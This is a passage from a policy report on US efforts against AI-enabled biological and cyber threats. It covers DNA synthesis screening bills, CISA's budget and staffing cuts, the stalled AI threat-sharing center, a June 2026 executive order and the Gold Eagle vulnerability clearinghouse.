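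The signatories saw "a real possibility" that AI would meaningfully erode the lack of knowledge that has kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons. Two years earlier, NTIA had doubted that a lack of information was the main obstacle. Both views support controlling physical materials. Such controls become more important if AI removes the knowledge barrier, and they were always the best defense if access to materials was the main obstacle.

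People on both sides of the argument about open models can support screening. The burden falls on DNA suppliers, so executives of AI companies give up almost nothing by supporting it. Anthropic went somewhat further the same month, proposing a policy framework that combined steps to prepare society for biological and cyber threats with duties for the most advanced developers, including tests of their models.

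The support of DNA companies is more striking because they would have to comply. The chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. So did James Diggans, who handles policy and biosecurity at Twist and chairs the IGSC's board. Companies like these largely screen already, so a law would cost them less than it would cost competitors that don't.

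### The bills in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, Republican of Arkansas, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, Democrat of Minnesota, is working on it with him. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, whoever pays for the DNA. The department would have a year from enactment to issue the rules, according to CongressDocket. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* also lists a NIST "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, meant to help officials adapt policy as the technology changes, and a government review of its scattered biosecurity powers, with a plan to fill the gaps.

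A House bill on the security of DNA synthesis, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197* (2026)). ChinaTalk mentions a narrower bill by August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, which is probably this one. A third bill, H.R. 3029, would have NIST research ways to improve screening tools and standards, according to Congress.wiki. It would support the weakest part of the policy but would not require anyone to screen orders.

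NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 into one bill that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer has federal money. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would have authority to test and verify screeners. NTI hopes for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed expire with the current Congress, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even on this schedule, the rules would probably not bind private buyers' suppliers before 2028, and NIST would still need an appropriation for its testing and verification.

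A law would also be harder to undo. The November policy is an executive decision that a later president can change, and the White House plans to review it at least every four years. The 2024 Framework lasted two and a half years, and suppliers knew for more than half of that time that it would be replaced. A company deciding whether to buy screening software and hire reviewers will want more certainty. The Congressional Research Service's options for Congress include codifying the policy, or leaving the subject to the executive branch and overseeing how it carries out the policy.

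### Cost and regulatory capture

The industry's support may help a bill pass, but it also raises concerns about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Hopkins names capture as one of the main challenges for screening policy, along with gridlock in Congress and limits on the government's authority to regulate. Established suppliers could use a screening law to raise their smaller rivals' costs, and vendors of screening software would gain customers who had to buy. Standards could also reflect what the established companies already do, even where a better method exists.

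These motives don't make the rule a bad one. If some companies save money by skipping a check that protects everyone, the law should remove that advantage, even though their competitors profit. A more useful test is whether a small supplier can comply at a reasonable cost. The 2024 Framework allowed free open-source tools, and the cost now depends largely on whether NIST verifies one. If it does, a new company could meet the sequence requirement for little more than the cost of staff time to review flagged orders. If only a few commercial products pass, their owners will be able to charge more, and federally funded scientists will pay more for DNA.

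The burden on legitimate science deserves the same attention. Monrad and colleagues include cheap and easy access to genetic material for legitimate customers among their four conditions for success. Most customers have ordinary purposes, so a system that delays one harmless order in a hundred would inconvenience far more researchers than the number of attackers it could stop. But ChinaTalk points out that a system can work 99.9 percent of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap. Stricter software misses fewer dangerous orders but delays more harmless ones. NIST will have to decide how strict to be when it writes the algorithm, and the companies that already screen orders will know more about the consequences than anyone else it can consult.

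## CISA, its budget and the AI threat-sharing center

The Action Plan's main promise on cyber defense was the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), where companies and officials would exchange warnings about threats to AI systems. The White House gave the job of running it to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose cyber agency, CISA, had already lost about a third of its staff. There is no sign that the center had opened by late November 2026, sixteen months after the plan.

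### What CISA and the sharing centers do

Congress created CISA in 2018, during President Trump's first term. The agency defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, banks and water utilities, defend theirs. It can order a civilian agency to fix a security flaw but has little power to compel a private utility to do so, so it relies on warnings, free assessments, training and advisers in regional offices.

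Organizations in one sector warn each other through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. Suppose a hospital receives an email that tries to install malicious software. Its security team sends the address of the attacker's server to the health sector's center. Analysts there check the report, remove the hospital's name and pass the address on so that other hospitals can block it. The system fails if the first hospital keeps quiet because it fears a lawsuit or bad publicity.

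The AI-ISAC would be the first such center for a technology instead of a sector. The White House told DHS to set it up with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies share information with each other and the government, which could then warn businesses about new kinds of phishing, malware that operates by itself, or flaws in AI models. The White House also wanted DHS to advise companies on AI threats and CISA to cover AI in its playbooks for responding to attacks.

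CISA had done some of the groundwork for the AI-ISAC. In January 2025 its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and foreign governments, published a playbook on how AI developers and users could voluntarily share information about incidents. But when the Action Plan came out that July, Cybersecurity Dive warned that layoffs at CISA could make it harder for the agency to take on the new center.

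### A memo under review

On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, who then led CISA's cybersecurity work, told reporters that the plan for the center was "a pre-decisional memo right now", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Agencies were still reviewing a draft with several options, and he knew of no timeline. He wanted to balance government and industry leadership and avoid duplicating what companies already had. He worried that companies would form a separate group if the government got the design wrong.

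A private association based at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida had already started its own "AI-ISAC" in October 2025, as announced in AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). Two former DHS officials were due to speak at the launch, but the announcement does not present the group as the center the White House had ordered.

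As of July 2026, the newest article on CyberScoop's AI-ISAC news page was from February 3. Officials may have kept working privately, but a sharing center cannot do much until potential members know it exists.

Andersen attributed the delay to questions about the center's design, not to money. Members run most ISACs, so the government might not have to pay much for this one. But officials still had to settle the plan, and DHS's funding lapsed eleven days after he spoke. Congress took almost eleven weeks to restore it.

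### Three years of budgets

The AI-ISAC came with no money of its own, and CISA's budget was shrinking.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's request | No figure found | About $2.4 billion | About $2.4 billion |
| House | No figure found | $2.7 billion (subcommittee, June 2025) | $2.4 billion (committee bill, June 2026) |
| Senate | No figure found | No committee vote, and no CISA figure found for a December 2025 draft | No figure found |
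| Enacted | About $2.9 billion | About $2.6 billion (April 30, 2026) | No full-year law found |
| Positions | 3,732 | 2,649 requested | No reliable figure found |
| Staff in the budget supplement | 3,292 | 2,324 requested | Up to 766 fewer requested |

Trump asked to cut CISA's budget for 2026 by $495 million, or 17 percent of its 2025 budget of $2.9 billion. According to MeriTalk, a House subcommittee approved a cut of only $134 million, or 5 percent, after members of both parties objected to the president's request.

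MeriTalk gives the two cuts as 16 percent and 4.6 percent, which cannot both be shares of the same total. The 4.6 percent figure fits a 2025 budget of about $2.9 billion, and the 16 percent figure fits the $3.01 billion in Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0*. These budgets differ by about $100 million, nearly as much as the House panel wanted to cut. A third figure, $420 million, is the fall in CISA's operating funds alone, from $2.38 billion to $1.96 billion. Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* (2025) first gave it as the total cut and later corrected it.

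The final cut to CISA's budget was between the two proposed. In January 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on $2.6 billion, about $300 million (10 percent) less than the year before, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). That was about three-fifths of the cut Trump had requested. SC Media's *House OKs Homeland Security spending legislation* gives almost the same figures for the bill that the House sent to the president in April.

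The bill took three months to become law because Congress was fighting over immigration enforcement. DHS had already lacked annual appropriations from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and for three days around the start of February 2026. The third lapse, from February 14 to April 30, was the longest in the department's history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). DHS had no annual funding for about 120 of the first 211 days of the fiscal year.

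In April 2026 the White House proposed cutting CISA's 2027 funding by $707 million in its budget summary, but the budget's appendix reduced it by only about $360 million. Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense* points out the discrepancy but has no explanation for it. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) describes a fall from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion, a cut of about $500 million. The three cuts are 24, 12 and 17 percent of $2.9 billion, respectively.

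Different starting points may explain part of the gap, because Congress had not yet settled the 2026 budget when the White House wrote the request. The summary may also count every program the White House wanted to close, without subtracting money it would move to other work at CISA. A budget of $2.4 billion would be only about 8 percent below the $2.6 billion that Congress enacted four weeks later.

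House Republicans also settled on $2.4 billion for 2027. CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut* reports that they would move $100 million from earlier appropriations to CISA's main work, and that Democrats counted the bill as a cut of $250 million, or about 10 percent. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill 34 to 27 on June 11, 2026. If it becomes law, CISA will receive roughly as much in 2027 as Trump requested for 2026.

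### Positions, staff and people

The president's 2026 request also comes with two sets of job figures. Federal News Network, citing CISA's budget justification, the detailed case that an agency sends to Congress, reported a fall from 3,732 to 2,649 funded positions, some of which were vacant. Defense One, citing a White House budget supplement, reported a fall from 3,292 to 2,324 full-time employees.

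The second set probably counts full-time equivalents, the usual measure in federal budgets. One full-time equivalent is a year of full-time work, so a job filled halfway through the year counts as one position but only half a full-time equivalent. The totals differ, but the cut is about 29 percent by either measure (1,083 positions or 968 staff).

Neither figure is a count of the people working at CISA. Axios reported in July 2025 that a third of the workforce had already left through buyouts, early retirement or layoffs. A third of 3,292 is about 1,100, and losing that many would leave CISA with slightly fewer people than Trump had requested, almost a year before Congress passed the 2026 budget.

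For 2027 the White House proposed cutting as many as 766 full-time CISA employees, another quarter of the staff, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. That implies a starting point of about 3,000, probably several hundred more than CISA then employed, so much of the cut would remove vacant jobs. SiliconANGLE reports a fall from about 3,700 to 2,600 for 2027, but those numbers almost exactly match the 2026 request and probably come from it.

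### Where the 2026 cuts would fall

Kristi Noem, then the Homeland Security Secretary, presented the planned cuts as the end of CISA's work on elections and disinformation. At a hearing in May 2025, she accused the agency of becoming "the ministry of truth" under President Biden. This grievance dates from 2020, when CISA contradicted Trump's false claims of widespread election fraud. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates the agency with Chris Krebs, who was its director in 2020 and vouched for the security of that year's election.

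The requested cut is much wider. The position figures in the table come from Federal News Network, and the percentages and the last row before the total are calculated from them.

| Division | 2025 positions | Requested for 2026 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,267 | 1,063 | 16% |
| Integrated operations | 827 | 500 | 40% |
| Mission support | 788 | 570 | 28% |
| Infrastructure security | 343 | 325 | 5% |
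| Stakeholder engagement | 200 | 53 | 74% |
| Risk management | 179 | 58 | 68% |
| Emergency communications | 104 | 80 | 23% |
| Other | 24 | 0 | 100% |
| Total | 3,732 | 2,649 | 29% |

Election security accounted for 14 of the 1,083 positions (1.3 percent) and about $40 million of the $495 million (8 percent).

The administration had better arguments than Noem's. Another 224 of the positions belonged to a chemical plant inspection program whose legal authority Congress had let expire in 2023. CISA would also stop funding 301 vacant positions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Trump’s 2026 Budget Guts CISA* (2025). If none of these groups overlap, they and the election jobs account for 539 positions, about half of the cut. At least 544 more would come from the rest of the agency.

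Officials also argued that CISA should return to its core mission. Representative Mark Amodei, a Nevada Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on DHS's budget, said his bill would remove or merge duplicate contracts, "equity positions" and separate offices for election and chemical security so that CISA could concentrate on protecting federal networks. The request partly supports this argument, because the cybersecurity division would lose a smaller share of its positions than the agency as a whole.

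In dollars, however, the cybersecurity division would take the largest cut, $216 million, or 44 percent of the total. eSecurity Planet lists cuts of $45 million to training, $31 million to assessments that look for weaknesses and $20 million to services for government agencies. DHS argued that people could use free training materials instead and the assessments would concentrate on the most critical threats.

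Some of the largest proposed cuts would affect work that an AI-ISAC depends on. The stakeholder engagement division, which manages relations with companies and other governments, would lose $62 million. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which wrote the AI playbook, would lose $14 million, and the Joint Collaborative Environment, a shared system, would lose $36.5 million. In total, the White House asked Congress to cut about $113 million from existing channels between CISA and its partners. Less than two months later, it told DHS to create the AI-ISAC as a new channel.

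Some Republicans were uneasy too. Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York, who then chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, doubted that cutting staff would help CISA provide security "to the people that need it".

The White House repeated its argument about disinformation in the 2027 budget request. CISA had already closed several of the programs the White House wanted to cut, according to Security Management, so those cuts would save nothing. The request kept $1.4 billion for cybersecurity, mostly for work on federal networks and threat detection.

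### Money moved and posts left empty

DHS also moved nearly $144 million of CISA's surplus to Immigration and Customs Enforcement before Congress passed Trump's tax and spending law in July 2025, according to a senator cited by Axios. That is more than the House subcommittee wanted to cut from CISA's budget for the following year. The surplus came partly from losing staff, since an agency spends less when jobs are vacant.

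Congress tried to reverse some of the losses. The January 2026 agreement included $20 million for critical jobs, split evenly among five programs, including threat hunting and security advisers. In a statement attached to the bill, lawmakers told CISA to keep the workforce they had funded, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). The final law gave that statement the same standing as a negotiators' report (U.S. Congress, 2026). Agencies normally follow such reports, but the instructions in them have less legal force than the text of a law.

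By then the administration had begun to change course. In the spring of 2026 CISA's leaders told employees they planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" jobs. The House bill for 2027 includes $31 million for hiring. At an assumed cost of $200,000 a year per employee, that would pay for 155 people, and the $20 million for 2026 would pay for 100. CISA could probably pay for the rest with the salaries of people who had left. But 300 recruits would replace less than a third of those who left, and they would need time to learn the work and earn companies' trust.

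As of May 2026, CISA had no permanent director and had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Trump's nominee for director, Sean Plankey, had withdrawn, and Trump had not named another. CISA was not among the agencies that first received access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Andersen, the acting director, joined the White House's early calls with technology companies about the new models, but one of Axios' sources said he had little influence on the response.

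### How effective was CISA before the cuts?

Even before 2025, some experts doubted that CISA was good at protecting critical infrastructure, according to Axios, which does not name them or give their reasons. Their doubt is plausible because private companies run much of the infrastructure and can ignore CISA's advice.

Denise Anderson, president of the health sector's information-sharing center, took CISA's first layoffs seriously but thought "the sky isn't falling, yet", according to Health-ISAC's *ISAC chief on CISA security rollbacks*. At that point, the layoffs affected a small part of the workforce.

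Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told Axios in July 2025 that some infrastructure operators had heard nothing from CISA for months. By May 2026, according to an industry source, cuts at CISA and uncertainty about its future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share intelligence with. Daniel and most of the other named critics held security posts under earlier presidents, so they may overrate the old system. But losing contact with companies is a specific failure, and it matters for the AI threat-sharing center because the center's purpose is to share information.

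If CISA achieved little before the cuts, the country lost less from them than the budget figures suggest. That would also be a reason against asking DHS to run the AI-ISAC, and a reason to repair CISA's relations with companies. The president's 2026 request would instead have cut nearly three-quarters of the positions in the division that maintains those relations.

### States and companies lose their forums

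CISA had also paid for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns state and local governments about attacks and helps them respond. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it. CISA's funding agreement with the non-profit ended on September 30, 2025, and the MS-ISAC began charging its members. Large states can afford the fees more easily than small towns, which often have no security staff.

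Other federal money for states was running out at the same time. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2021 law provided $1 billion over four years in grants for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The last $100 million became available in fiscal 2025, and the law provided nothing for 2026. Andrew Grotto, a White House cyber official under Presidents Obama and Trump, told Axios that states would need more funding to take over what CISA was dropping, and that AI tools would need years to replace it. He called expecting a rural water utility to hold off China's intelligence service "a fool's errand".

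In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI to explore how AI could improve the defenses of state and local governments and infrastructure operators. It is too early to judge the pilot, and it does not replace a permanent federal budget.

Companies also lost a formal forum for discussing weaknesses with officials. Since 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) had let them do so without holding public meetings. DHS abolished it early in 2025, and its successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), did not appear until the summer of 2026.

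*CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four kinds of council: those that represent a single sector, those that deal with threats to several sectors, those for industries outside the official list of sectors, and regional councils for local risks. The third kind could suit AI developers, who have no sector of their own, though CISA has not announced one for them.

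ANCHOR-CI may be an improvement on the old council, CIPAC. Andersen pointed out that CIPAC's founders had not mentioned cybersecurity and that some operators had no clear place in the council. But ANCHOR-CI is a framework for advice and meetings, not a center that handles warnings every day. Its authority lasts two years unless the Homeland Security Secretary extends it.

### Cyber defense at other agencies

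CISA's budget is only part of what the United States spends on cyber defense, so a cut there could in principle reflect a move of money to other agencies. The 2026 request does not support that explanation for civilian agencies. It would have reduced civilian cybersecurity spending by 10 percent from its 2024 level, according to Axios. Defense One gives figures for several agencies:

- The Energy Department's cybersecurity office, which helps to protect the electricity grid, would fall from $222 million to $179 million, a cut of 19 percent.
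- The National Science Foundation's spending on computer science research would fall from $952 million to $346 million, or by 64 percent.
- The FBI, which investigates cybercrime, would lose $560 million and nearly 1,900 staff across all its work.
- The National Cyber Director's office would lose $2 million but keep its 85 employees.

These are requests, and Congress may have rejected some of them, as it did part of the cut to CISA.

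Military spending, by contrast, rose. The White House requested $1.5 trillion for national defense for 2027, and the Pentagon has a large role in cyber defense. It is unclear how much of the request would pay for cyber defense, or how much of the benefit would reach a hospital or a water utility. Total federal spending on cyber defense may therefore have risen even as help for civilian operators fell.

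The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave DHS $191 billion, the largest package in the department's history. It assigned most of the money to six agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, but not CISA. In the 2027 House bill, Republicans pointed to $11.3 million for DHS's own cybersecurity and $5 million for a cybercrime center. Together these equal about 7 percent of the cut that Democrats calculated for CISA.

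### The executive order of June 2026

The administration's main response to AI-assisted hacking was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

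Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would speed up the defense of civilian federal networks and expand programs for AI-based defensive tools. He also told it to help state and local governments and infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools. The Action Plan had not included such help for operators.

The tools could include "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking ability crosses a threshold that the National Security Agency sets. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A small utility might therefore get to use a powerful closed model before attackers can, as some American infrastructure operators briefly could in June when the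 government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5. Trump ruled out any mandatory license for releasing a model.

Trump's order is another unfunded directive, which agencies must carry out "subject to the availability of appropriations". He asked the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programs had money for developers of AI tools that detect software flaws. He also told the government's personnel office to expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists, which may help CISA if it can keep the people it hires.

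Trump's order told the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director. It does not mention the AI-ISAC. Axios described the draft as a shift away from CISA's central role in finding and warning about flaws.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on July 14, 2026, twelve days after the deadline. AI tools now find flaws in large numbers, and the clearinghouse is meant to stop companies from wasting effort on the same ones.

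CISA manages the Gold Eagle clearinghouse jointly with the Pentagon and the Treasury, which led the effort to create it. If a bank and a power company each use an AI model to check a piece of open-source software and report the same flaw, Gold Eagle staff recognize the duplicate and confirm that the flaw is real. A team of government and industry engineers then decides how urgent it is and works on a repair. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle passes flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for this purpose.

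The government set up Gold Eagle with its "existing authorities and resources" (White House, 2026). That probably allowed a quick start, but it means the three departments must staff it from their own budgets. The White House announced that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but has not published how many Gold Eagle has handled or how many of those software makers have fixed. The number fixed matters more, because repairs were the slow step after DARPA's contest.

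The White House declined to name the companies involved in Gold Eagle, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross did say that they include developers of open-source AI models, as Reuters reported in *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. This gives open-model developers a place in a federal defense program, which the Action Plan had not done. However, Cairncross did not present Gold Eagle as the reason the government can tolerate open models.

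It is also unclear who can use the clearinghouse. Gold Eagle was not open to the public when the law firm McDonald Hopkins described its launch in a briefing, *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026).

Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, but the White House also wanted the AI-ISAC to share news of attacks, such as a new phishing method or an AI agent that has broken into a company. The government was still looking for ways to get reports of attacks in November 2026. On November 12, Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, as well as national standards for how AI developers report incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

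The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large companies, already does some of the cross-sector work that the White House had assigned to DHS, though it is not a sharing center for AI. On November 25 it announced that chief executives from six more sectors had joined, including health care, chemicals and food. It published advice on preparing for AI-driven attacks and exchanges information with the existing ISACs. Its members are mostly companies that can pay for their own defenses.

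All these arrangements depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with the agency and was due to expire in December 2026. The law protects companies that monitor their networks for threats and share what they find, since some of that monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping laws. Renewing it would cost the government little. Without it, a company might decide that the legal risk outweighs the benefit of warning others through Gold Eagle, an existing ISAC or an AI-ISAC that DHS has yet to open.
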